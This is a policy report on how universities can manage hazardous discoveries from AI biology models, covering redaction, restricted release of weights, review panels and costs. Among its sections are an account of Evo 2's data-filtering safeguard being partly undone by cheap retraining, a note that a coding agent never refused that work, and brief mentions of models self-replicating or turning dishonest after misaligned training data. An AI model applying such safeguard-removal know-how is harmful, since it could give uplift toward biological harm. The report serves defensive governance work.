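IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment intended to pay for the programme permanently. Horvitz believes no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before this arrangement. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study in a different journal, also withheld its supplementary data and directed requests to IBBIS.

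A university lab could copy most of this, but probably not the endowment, so it would need a funder to pay for storage and review. Hacking agents are outside IBBIS's field, so a lab that built one would also need a different host. Independence is another concern. Both papers have an author from IBBIS, so a scientist who wants to use the data to challenge the results has to apply to an organisation that helped produce them. The expert committee may handle such requests fairly, but Horvitz's account gives no figures for applications, approvals or waiting times.

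### What redaction costs reviewers and other scientists

A redacted paper can leave a mistake uncorrected for longer. In 2013, scientists at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin would work against it. The sequence became public about a year later, and in 2015 federal scientists reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. Withholding the sequence had made it harder for other laboratories to find out that the threat was less serious than the first papers had suggested.

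Showing the missing details to peer reviewers reduces this problem, but each reviewer is one more person who could leak them. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions with anyone else or enter them into unapproved language models. USENIX asks authors to show reviewers even the material they won't publish, if at all possible. Authors have to provide it through an anonymous link that doesn't track visitors, so the lab can't keep a record of who has opened it. Before sending anything dangerous this way, the lab should ask the program chairs for an exception.

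A safer option at a journal would be for the editor and the lab to agree on two named specialists, who would read the withheld section on the lab's own computer and check whether it supports the paper's claims. This is much harder at a conference with double-blind review, where authors and reviewers aren't supposed to know each other's names.

NeurIPS expects every paper to include enough information to reproduce its results, though a description of the code can count towards this. A lab can sometimes satisfy the rule by publishing a complete example on a harmless protein or a simulated network. This offers less protection when the method itself is hazardous, because a reader could apply the same steps to a dangerous target.

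Tiered access lets approved scientists check the real data, but a nondisclosure agreement could stop them from publishing the evidence for a criticism. The agreement should let them report that a result failed to replicate and share the details confidentially with the editor.

### How long does a redaction last?

A rough model can help a lab decide. Suppose that other researchers would publish the missing details after an average of *T* months, and that they are equally likely to do so in any month. The chance that the redaction still holds after *t* months is

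*P* = e^(−*t*/*T*)

| Average time until someone else publishes | Still holds after 3 months | After 7 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 61% | 31% | 2% |
| 1 year | 78% | 56% | 14% |
| 5 years | 95% | 89% | 67% |

The seven months correspond to a long USENIX embargo, and the two years to Microsoft's project. If others would take a year on average to work out the details, the embargo has a slightly better than even chance of lasting, but two years of secrecy would probably fail.

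Prompts and software for hacking agents probably belong in the first two rows. Newer models overtook the Illinois agent within two years, and the Toronto group's paper came out a month after related work. Sequences or measurements that took a laboratory years to produce may belong in the third row. Because these are judgements, a lab should also ask someone outside the project to make them.

The model is probably too optimistic over long periods, because better AI tools make it easier to fill in a missing method. A gap that would take a specialist a month to fill today might take an AI agent an hour in two years. The lab can repeat the reconstruction test every year with the best tools it can run on its own machines, and release the details once hiding them no longer slows anyone down.

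## Can the model, code and data still be released?

Labs can release most biological models in full. If testing shows that a model gives serious uplift, or can't rule it out, the lab should keep the weights on machines it controls, because no known safeguard reliably works once the public can download them.

### What weights give away that a paper doesn't

A paper about predicting immune escape shows readers that it can be done and roughly how, but they still have to gather data, write code and train a working model. Someone who downloads the weights skips those steps and needs only enough skill to run a program, though an AI agent may be able to run it for them.

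Cutting a dangerous passage from a paper works until somebody reconstructs it, but safeguards in a downloaded model are weaker. The user can retrain the model, and the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw access, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Copies also spread quickly. Users downloaded versions of the Evo 2 genome model more than 100,000 times in about a year, according to *Evo 2*, Arc Institute's review of the model's first year.

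Chatbots can refuse dangerous requests, though open-weight ones do so less often. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that, of 52 models tested, the most cautious refused almost every dangerous biology prompt, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Protein and genome models generally can't refuse, because they process sequences, and a sequence doesn't show what the user wants it for.

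The lab should decide about the code and data separately from the weights. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its weights in May 2024, but most of the training data were public, and about six months later MIT students matched its accuracy with Boltz-1. A lab that withholds its weights but posts its training code and a carefully cleaned set of hazardous data may leave little work for anyone trying to reproduce the model. Code that only runs the model is usually harmless without the weights.

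### The options, from full release to none

| Option | Main cost | Who runs it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | The lab gives up all control | Nobody, after the upload | Nothing |
| Removing hazardous training data | Retraining, if the model already exists; weaker results on useful virus research | The lab | Casual misuse, until someone trains the ability back in |
| Staged release | Months of delay and repeated testing | The lab, with outside testers | Early spread of the strongest version |
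| Hosted access with logging | Computing and staff for as long as the service lasts | The university or a specialist host | Copying and retraining of the weights |
| Vetted download | Staff time for checks and agreements | The university or a data repository | Access by strangers, but not leaks by approved users |
| Destruction | Loss of the model and of the chance to recheck results | The lab, with the computing office | Theft or later release of that copy, but not rebuilding |

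It is easiest to remove data before training starts. A lab that discovers the hazard afterwards has to retrain the model from scratch. That is trivial if training takes a day on one processor, but the lab may not be able to afford it for a large model.

In a staged release, the lab usually publishes a smaller or weaker version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Holding back the larger version can withhold real ability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary protein models got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But the lab has to be willing to stop after the first stage, and if it has already announced a date for the full version, it has only delayed the release.

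Hosting the model gives the lab more control than any other option that still lets outsiders use it. The host can suspend users and block particular inputs. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a viral protein model, gives the example of the AlphaFold 3 web server, which does not make predictions for certain viral proteins. The host can also log queries, but logs help only if somebody reads them, and the host has to protect them because they may contain users' unpublished designs.

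Hosting can also prevent useful research. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) used Evo 2's internal signals to detect antimicrobial resistance in mixed DNA samples. An ordinary web interface wouldn't have allowed this defensive work, because it returns only the model's answers. A host could run approved analyses of the model's internals for outside researchers, but that takes more staff.

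A vetted download is still risky because an approved user has the whole model and can retrain it, copy it or leave it on an unprotected server. The lab could put a different digital watermark in each copy to trace a leak, but Chan and colleagues note that users can weaken or remove watermarks by altering the weights. Vetted downloads suit collaborators whose security the lab has checked, or models of moderate concern.

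Destroying the model makes sense after an outside review if nobody has a good defensive use for it, or if the lab can't protect it. The lab has to delete backups and intermediate versions too, and may need permission, since many universities and funders require researchers to keep their data for several years. If someone could retrain the model in a day, destroying the weights achieves little unless the lab also protects the data and the training recipe.

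The lab can combine restricted access, partial publication and delayed release. For example, if its model predicts immune escape better than any public tool, the lab could keep the weights on one secure machine, run approved requests from vaccine groups, and publish the benchmark scores. It could then compare the model with public tools every year and release the weights once they no longer add any dangerous capability.

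### What happened with Evo 2

Evo 2 is probably the best-documented attempt to release a powerful biological model openly while keeping a dangerous ability out of it. The Arc Institute built it with the chip company NVIDIA and researchers at Stanford, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco. In February 2025 they released the weights, code and training data, which came from more than 128,000 genomes. The training data left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, but included viruses that infect bacteria. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) said the scientists had ensured the model "would not return productive answers" about the excluded pathogens.

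In tests, the developers found that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. When they tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random", according to Arc Institute.

Two groups then investigated whether further training could restore the missing ability. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, retrained a smaller version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. They tested whether it could identify mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 escape immunity, although that virus was not in its training data. The retrained model scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original model did no better than guessing, and the public tool EVEScape, built for this task, scored 0.8.

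*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the model ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses. Retraining raised the average correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a protein model trained without any exclusions. The paper also found about as much of this information inside the released model before retraining, so the exclusion had partly hidden the ability instead of removing it. In a separate test of predicting viral sequences, the gains from retraining carried over easily to closely related viruses but much less to more distant ones.

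These results don't contradict the developers' finding about generated proteins, because neither group tested whether a retrained Evo 2 could generate working proteins. The restored abilities were also weak. A correlation of 0.16 is a poor guide to which mutations matter, and Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities are "still limited and not readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

Retraining has since become easier. In March 2026 an AI engineer on Righetti and colleagues' team, who had no background in biology, tried to repeat the work of Black's group with a coding agent. The attempt took a weekend and cost about $760. The agent never refused. Black and colleagues had withheld their dataset, so the agent assembled a substitute. The retrained model got better at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses wasn't statistically significant. The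 engineer also had training code that another group had published in the meantime, which suggests that releasing code can weaken a safeguard even when the model's weights stay the same. Righetti and colleagues think the risk from Evo 2 itself is most likely low, since better public models exist for the dangerous tasks.

### How much does removing data achieve?

The Evo 2 studies couldn't compare the model with a version whose training data included the missing viruses, because nobody has trained one. Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, made that comparison for protein models by training models of the ESM-2 design at five sizes, with and without viral proteins.

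In the largest model, removing the viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124 and hardly changed the results for other proteins. But much of that drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and for some families the correlation barely fell. A lab that removes data should therefore check each virus family it is worried about, because the average can drop even when the model predicts mutation effects in some families almost as well as before.

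Further training almost entirely restored the lost performance. For the largest model it took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or just under $80 of computing. Training that model on about 315 billion tokens in the first place took roughly

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

At the same prices, undoing the safeguard would cost about $19,000, or around 0.4% of the cost of training the model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models, but a university is unlikely to train one.

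Maiwald and colleagues studied one model design, trained each model once, and measured performance on viral proteins, which is only a rough guide to the ability to cause harm. They withheld their weights, data and retraining code.

The effects of removing training data seem to last longer in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that its filtered models withstood more retraining than earlier studies had used to test other safeguards. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could undo that filtering for less than $100.

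Another technical option is to train a model so that the sensitive knowledge sits in a removable part of the network, then publish the model without that part and give the full version only to trusted users. Chan and colleagues also describe "weight locking", which makes retraining less effective, though attackers who understood the method recovered some of the abilities. Both may be worth adding to a model that is already fairly safe to release.

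Removing data was a reasonable choice for Evo 2 because a retrained copy still performed worse than public tools. Removing data wouldn't be enough for a model that would outperform those tools once retrained. A lab can assume that someone with the data could restore the ability cheaply. It doesn't need to confirm this by retraining its own model, which would create the capability it is worried about.

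### How common are safeguards?

In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI tools for biology. They assessed 57 of the most advanced tools and rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, according to RAND's page for a follow-up project, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open, which would be eight of the 13. The index showed no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how easily people could get it, so developers didn't seem to be restricting the riskier tools more than the others.

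In 2026, Epoch AI published a newer and broader count, in which only 3.2% of 1,196 models had any documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models. Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 17 were specialised biological models, and that developers had removed dangerous sequences from the training data of about six of these. Epoch AI didn't test the safeguards it counted, so probably fewer are effective.

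Some developers without a technical safeguard have at least explained their reasoning. *Protein Set Transformer* argues that its model is low-risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. Most papers offer less than this, and any lab could write a similar paragraph. But a small share of the data is weak evidence of safety, because a model may learn a lot from a few examples. Testing the model for the capabilities on Pannu and colleagues' list would provide stronger evidence.

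### Proposals for controlling access

Companies are already restricting some of their models. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners, which used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. OpenAI has opened its Rosalind Biodefense programme to trusted developers and government partners. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) uses these examples to propose an "embargo window" for biological models, in which a developer that finds a worrying capability would hold back the model for a limited time while defenders prepare.

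Their conditions are stricter than a simple delay. The developer would name the capability that triggered the embargo, invite independent auditors and public-health groups, and write down what has to happen before release, such as an update to DNA-screening software. It would then report publicly on what changed. They think the 30-day period in the US government's voluntary scheme for frontier models is a poor guide for biology, where assessing a risk can take months.

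A university could adopt most of this without waiting for a law. Finding defenders who can make good use of the embargo is the difficult part. If there are none, as may be the case with immune escape, a temporary embargo could become permanent by default.

Other proposals focus on data. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which Righetti and colleagues describe. Under this system, researchers who wanted the most worrying new datasets would have to prove their identity and get approval for their intended use. In August, a RAND report also recommended protecting biological tools and datasets. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, says in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) that she wants "tiered systems of access" for the data most open to misuse. She worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities, than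 about those from companies, which are often already private. Both ideas were still proposals in early December 2026, and no government appears to have made either compulsory.

The results from Maiwald and colleagues support controlling data. Their models mostly failed to make up for a missing virus family by learning from other families, so somebody who lacks the data may not be able to restore the ability. But nobody can recall the many virus sequences that are already public. Controls would be most useful for new laboratory measurements, such as which mutations help a virus to spread. A lab that owns unpublished measurements may have more reason to protect them than to protect its model's weights.

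### Objections to restricting access

Managed access could favour wealthy universities. A committee under pressure may approve Stanford in a day but ask a public-health laboratory in Kampala further questions. The Kampala laboratory may need the model more, because an outbreak is more likely nearby. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings share this concern and say that trust should depend on a person's role, competence and accountability. They would include scientists in the regions most at risk of an outbreak.

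Open weights aren't equally accessible either. The 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 needs expensive hardware, so a free hosted service could give a poorer laboratory more practical access than a download. To treat applicants fairly, the host could accept a reference from a local biosafety officer, publish how many applications it rejects from each region, and let people appeal. Appeals matter even when the conditions for access are light. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, only requires users to register and accept its terms. Research has continued under those conditions, and 38 of the models in Epoch AI's survey used the database, but some scientists have complained of losing access without a clear explanation.

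Funders may also have told the lab to share everything, but their rules usually allow exceptions. The EU's Horizon Europe programme asks for data to be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", and NIH's data-sharing policy allows legal and ethical limits. NIH has provided human genetic data through controlled access for well over a decade. A lab can therefore argue that managed access is a form of sharing. It should get the funder's agreement in writing, especially if the grant application promised open weights.

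A more practical objection is that a hosted model needs money after the grant ends. Maiwald and colleagues assume a price of $4 an hour for a high-end graphics processor, so running one all year would cost about $35,000, excluding staff. Few professors can promise that much every year for ten years. The lab could cut the computing cost to about $5,000 a year by collecting requests and running them one day a week, which is inconvenient but acceptable for most research. A shared national service would cost even less per model, though none appears to exist for hazardous academic models.

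The lab also needs to decide at the start what happens if the money runs out. It could name another institution to take over, or require the host to delete the weights. It shouldn't let the host publish them by default, because the model would be just as hazardous as before.

Some critics will suspect that a lab is restricting its model to keep an advantage over competitors. The lab can partly address this suspicion by letting outsiders decide who gets access and by setting a date to review the restrictions. It would also help if the lab gave up any exclusive commercial use of the model while the restrictions last.

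### If the hazard is in someone else's open-weight model

A lab that finds a hazardous capability in another group's public weights can't withdraw them, but it can avoid adding to the risk. It should keep its own retrained version private, along with any small add-on file that changes the original model's behaviour. Publishing that file would be much the same as publishing the dangerous model, because anyone can combine it with the public weights. The lab should also protect the data it used, particularly if it spent months selecting and cleaning them.

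The lab should still tell the developer, who may be about to release a stronger version or a better dataset. The developer can also warn groups that have built on the model, which could matter a lot for a popular base model such as ESM-2. The site hosting the weights could remove them or require users to identify themselves. That would stop some casual users, but it might draw attention to the model and prompt people to look for other copies.

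The lab then has to judge whether a public warning would tell attackers anything useful. Righetti and colleagues deliberately chose a task on which other public models already did better. Before publishing, they sent a draft to AI companies' safety teams, the US and UK testing institutes, the EU's AI Office and several biosecurity experts, and offered to delay publication by up to 90 days. Wei and colleagues justified publishing partly on the grounds that all the data and code they used were already public. If the lab's model can do more than other public tools, the lab should publish less than either group did. It should first help those who can still block a later step in an attack, such as companies that make DNA to order.

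## What should a university have in place beforehand?

To prepare for a hazardous finding, a university needs someone for researchers to call, a few people who can judge the finding, a safe place to store it, and somebody with the authority to pause a release. It doesn't need a company-style safety department. The most developed example outside industry comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. It wrote a frontier safety framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise working on AI safety, and then tested models against it.

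### The Shanghai framework

The framework has two kinds of threshold, which together create three zones. "Red lines" are outcomes the laboratory considers intolerable, and "yellow lines" are early warnings that a model could contribute to such an outcome.

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it |
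| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk falls |

The laboratory sets the boundaries between zones by asking where a model will run, who or what could cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. A protein model on an offline computer has the same abilities as a copy on a public website, but far fewer people can misuse it, so the two could belong in different zones.

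*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025) reports tests of 18 models in seven areas, from hacking and biology to self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and all stayed below the yellow line for hacking. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models reached it for self-replication. The lab couldn't rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

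A university that puts a "red line" in its policy should specify what a model has to do to cross it, because the term can mean different things. Fudan University's researchers used it for the ability to self-replicate, and said that systems built on Meta's and Alibaba's models had crossed it. Seven months later, the laboratory, which used the term for an intolerable outcome, put no model from either company in the red zone.

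A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* by Liu, Yu and colleagues, covered 13 newer models and five of the areas. Its hacking test had 32 environments, including networks that mixed vulnerable machines with secure ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.335 out of 1. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past an up-to-date firewall, but their results table shows three models, including Claude, beating one of the three firewalls. Without that result, Claude's score would be about 0.27. A colleague from another group could have spotted the mismatch in an afternoon, which is a good reason to have an outsider check a result before anyone acts on it.

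The latest version of the framework is 2.0, from July 2026. The model results are older and probably understate the current risk. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

A companion document from November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), may be more useful to universities because it covers models that anyone can download. It recommends judging such a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced outsider could make from its weights. A model would be in the green zone only if the risk remained acceptable after malicious retraining. A yellow-zone model could go to vetted researchers or run on the developer's own servers while the developer decides whether to release the weights.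 Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the document, similarly released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, starting with vetted security partners. The document applies only to general-purpose models near the frontier, but its test for the green zone also makes sense for a protein model.

### Which parts are worth copying?

A university group can easily copy the zones and the questions behind them, and it can also use the laboratory's testing software. The project's web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, offers DeepSafe, which includes more than 25 datasets, and DeepScan, which helps diagnose problems. Both are for language models and models that also handle images, so a group working on genome models would need its own tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from institutes in Beijing, is another framework with tests.

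The laboratory's example is less helpful on enforcement because all the models in both rounds of tests belonged to other developers, so the laboratory had no release of its own to stop. A university that finds its own model in the yellow zone has to know who will act on the result.

Company frameworks are often vague about this too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score only 54%.

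These scores are for written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it promises. The standard is also demanding for a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. But some of the gaps would matter a lot in a university. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed in advance, and a lab needs help with exactly these unexpected discoveries. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

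A university that copied a typical company framework would therefore get a long document with gaps where it most needed rules. It could fill some of these gaps more easily than a company, because it already has auditors and is used to committees that don't answer to the project's leader.

### A minimum arrangement

The arrangement below combines rules and proposals from different fields. No university or regulator appears to have published it as a whole.

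| Part | Minimum | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Named contact | One person outside the lab, with a deputy, whom anyone can call, including students | The contact that the 2026 US pathogen policy requires; US agencies' incident guidance on preparing staff |
| Standing panel | Four members with expertise in AI, computer security, biology and law, and no stake in the project | The US pathogen policy's rules on expertise and conflicts of interest; Germany's committees, which cover every field |
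| Trigger list | One page of yes-or-no questions | Pannu and colleagues' list of biological capabilities; Tse and colleagues on when to retest |
| Secure storage | An encrypted computer with no network connection, and a log of everyone who uses it | US agencies' incident guidance; Anthropic's requirements for outside testers |
| Outside channels | Named people at the main funder, a biosecurity body and the developers whose models the university uses most | O'Brien and colleagues' reporting proposal; SecureBio's arrangement with OpenAI |
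| Authority to pause | The contact can pause a release for ten working days, and the panel for 90 days at a time, with written reasons | METR on conditions for halting deployment; Stelling and colleagues on unclear decision rights; the time limits are an inference |

Bengio and colleagues note that some company frameworks provide for deleting a model's weights, while others provide only for pausing development. At first, a university panel needs only the power to pause. If the panel splits evenly, the pause should continue until an outside specialist has given an opinion.

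The trigger list could be as short as this. A researcher calls the contact if the answer to any question is yes:

- Does the model beat the best public tool at anything on Pannu and colleagues' list, such as predicting immune escape?
- Has it produced a specific molecule, sequence or protocol that a specialist thinks could cause severe harm?
- Has an agent broken into a realistic target, copied itself or acted outside its test?
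- Has removing a model's safeguards revealed a dangerous ability?
- Would anyone in the lab hesitate to present the result at a public seminar?

The last question is deliberately vague so it can catch hazards nobody thought to list. It will also produce false alarms, which are acceptable if a phone call can settle most of them.

The lab should go through the list before training or releasing a model. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change to a model's training data, training method, architecture, tools or form of release. Even a small change to the data can matter. Liu and colleagues found that making 1–5% of the training data misaligned was enough to make language models dishonest in unrelated areas.

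The same arrangement can work at different sizes:

| | Single lab | Department | Institute that trains large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | The department head or research-security officer | A member of staff with a deputy | A full-time safety lead who is independent of the training team |
| Panel | Two specialists on call from outside the lab | Four members, who also rehearse a case once a year | Four members plus outsiders, with regular audits |
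| Testing | One comparison with the best public tool | The same comparison, repeated by another group | Scheduled tests during training, with thresholds set in advance |
| Storage | One offline computer | A shared offline server | A separate cluster with its own security staff |
| Written rules | The trigger list | The list and two pages on who decides what | A full framework |

The large institute could start from METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a public-domain template based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A single lab doesn't need anything that long, and a one-page list on the wall could be better than a long policy that nobody reads.

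### An invented case

A doctoral student at a US university fine-tunes a public protein model to design shells for gene therapy. These are the outer coats of harmless viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells, and she wants shells that the patient's antibodies won't recognise. To see how well the method generalises, she tries it on published measurements for a common respiratory virus. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scores 0.91 at predicting which mutations let the virus evade antibodies, and the best public tool scores 0.78. She has a conference deadline in 24 days.

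**Day 0.** The first question on the trigger list applies, so she stops her queued runs and calls the contact, who pauses the release of the weights. A system administrator moves the weights to the offline computer. The contact then calls the university's contact for dangerous pathogen research. The two contacts agree that the federal 24-hour reporting rule probably doesn't apply, because nobody has done or planned any laboratory work on the virus, and they record their reasons.

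**Day 1.** According to the log, a co-author in France has an earlier version of the model. The export-control office finds that the virus isn't on a control list and checks the rules on recipients and end uses. The co-author can keep her copy, but she agrees to take it offline.

On day 4, the panel meets for an hour. It asks whether the model is better than public tools at predicting immune escape in viruses that were not in its training data. It approves one test, using published measurements, and tells the lab not to rank any new mutations.

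On day 9, a researcher from another group repeats the original result and finds that some test measurements had leaked into the training data. With those removed, the score falls to 0.83. In the approved test on other viruses, the model outperforms the public tool by a similar margin.

**On day 11,** the panel splits two to two. Its AI and legal members think a lead of 0.05 is too small to justify a restriction, while its biologist and security specialist think it could save a skilled team months of laboratory work. Because of the tie, the weights stay on hold, and the panel asks a virologist at another university for an opinion. All four members agree that the student can submit her gene-therapy results.

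**Day 24.** She submits the paper on time. In it, she mentions that the weights are under a safety review but doesn't name the respiratory virus. She also leaves that test out of the supplementary files because the conference may publish them.

**Day 30.** The virologist thinks the predictions would help vaccine developers more than attackers, but sees no need to release the weights while the model outperforms every public tool. The panel votes three to one to keep them private. The contact then warns the developer of the original protein model, without describing the fine-tuning method. The developer is about to release a stronger version and agrees to run the same comparison first.

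On day 101, the first 90-day pause ends. The panel renews it and lets two vaccine groups send in sequences, which a staff scientist runs on the offline computer.

**Day 170.** The conference publishes the gene-therapy paper. The student's examiners read the withheld chapter of her thesis in the lab, and she graduates.

**Day 191.** The panel renews the pause once more.

On day 250, another group publishes a tool that scores 0.84. The panel compares it with the student's model, finds that the model no longer adds anything dangerous, and lets her publish the remaining results and the weights.

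The leaked measurements accounted for more than half of the model's apparent lead. If the lab had written to the government on day 0, it would have described a much more dangerous model than the one it had. Waiting would have been harder to defend if the model had been running on a public website, where people could have misused it while the panel deliberated.

The university also paused the release of only the weights and one set of results. Pausing the whole project would have made the student miss her deadline without making anyone safer.

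### Objections to institutional review

There is some evidence that non-experts can judge technical research well if they have time and access to specialists, though researchers may object to a lawyer and a computer scientist judging virology. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study it. After several months of hearings the board recommended letting the research continue with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

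Experts don't always agree. When the US advisory board reversed its advice on the two H5N1 papers in 2012, it voted 12 to 6 on Ron Fouchier's. A university panel will face similar disagreements with fewer members and less time, so it should treat its first answer as temporary and record the minority's reasons.

Delay is a more serious problem, because a pause can easily outlast the reason for it. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS while it wrote a new policy. Some projects received exemptions within months, but the pause lasted until December 2017. The projects the government paused in 2025 were still waiting for new rules when it announced its 2026 policy.

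Those pauses had no fixed end. A university can require its panel to meet within a week and make every pause expire unless the panel renews it. But a dangerous model could then be released because the panel was too busy to meet, so if the panel misses a deadline, the head of research should have to decide in writing within five days.

Review can also discourage researchers from looking for hazards, because a lab that tests its model could face a three-month pause that it would avoid by not testing. The researchers' goodwill towards Stanford's ethics review is mildly encouraging, but that panel looks at plans for new projects, and a professor with a finished paper may be less patient. The university can reduce the incentive to stay quiet by requiring every lab to complete the trigger list before releasing a model, and by promising not to punish anyone who reports an honest mistake.

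Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues argue in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) that good rules can help people adopt a technology, as traffic codes and driving licences did for cars. Several of them build AI systems for research, so they have no obvious reason to want unnecessary rules. But they argue by analogy, and nobody appears to have measured whether a review panel speeds up or slows down AI research.

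A panel could also threaten academic freedom. A university might use it to suppress a study that embarrasses a donor, or to stop a security researcher from exposing a flaw in a company's product. A purely advisory panel, like most of Germany's committees, would reduce this risk but couldn't stop a release.

A compromise would be to give the panel binding authority over particular weights, code, data and methods, but not over a paper's conclusions. The panel could act only when there is a risk of severe harm, and the researcher could appeal to someone outside the university. In the US, the export-control office should check the policy's wording before the university adopts it.

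Students have the most to lose from a pause, but protecting them is fairly cheap. At a stipend of $40,000 a year, extending a student's funding by three months would cost $10,000. The university should promise students this extension before they have anything to report.

### Who should pay?

Unless somebody paid for it, a review panel for AI would be another unfunded duty like the ones biosafety staff complained about in Reno.

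The basic cost is fairly low, at about $15,500 a year, or roughly 0.5% of the income of a department with $3 million a year in grants. This assumes that a full-time member of staff costs $150,000 a year. The total covers 5% of the contact's time ($7,500), two days a year from each of four panel members (about $5,500), and a $10,000 offline computer that lasts four years ($2,500 a year). These figures are guesses, and a difficult case or a large model would cost much more.

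Funders are the obvious source of money, because they want open research and can require safeguards as a condition of a grant. They could allow a small charge on every grant that involves training or adapting a model, so that labs don't have to ask for money after they find a hazardous capability. But this wouldn't raise anything from projects without a grant, and a student can fine-tune a small model in a day on a computer the university already owns. The university should therefore pay for the contact, so that every student has someone to call.

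A small university may have more trouble finding the experts than finding the money. Suppose it has a serious case once every five years on average. A panel member serving for three years would have about a 55% chance of never seeing one. Ten such universities sharing a panel would expect six cases in the same period, enough to give the panel's members some practice.

Universities already share ethics boards. Since 2018, NIH has generally required US studies that follow the same plan at several sites to use a single board, so many universities have accepted another institution's review of research on people. A regional panel for AI could work similarly. Its members might compete with the lab whose unpublished work they read, so the lab should be able to object to a particular member, and the panel should have substitutes ready.

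A national service would be better at expensive testing. It could provide isolated computers and specialists that no regional panel could afford. It could also keep an up-to-date record of what public models can do. Concordia AI's monitoring platform already does some of this tracking. At launch, it covered models from 15 developers and tracked hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. But comparing leading developers' models is very different from receiving a university's secret findings. A national service that received such findings would also be an attractive target for spies.

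A regional panel that can send difficult tests to a national service would probably serve small universities best. The contact person and the power to impose the first pause should stay on campus, because a student who finds a hazardous capability on a Friday evening can't wait for a committee in another city. Funders could pay for the panel through membership fees based on each university's research income, so that a small college with one computational biologist could afford to join.
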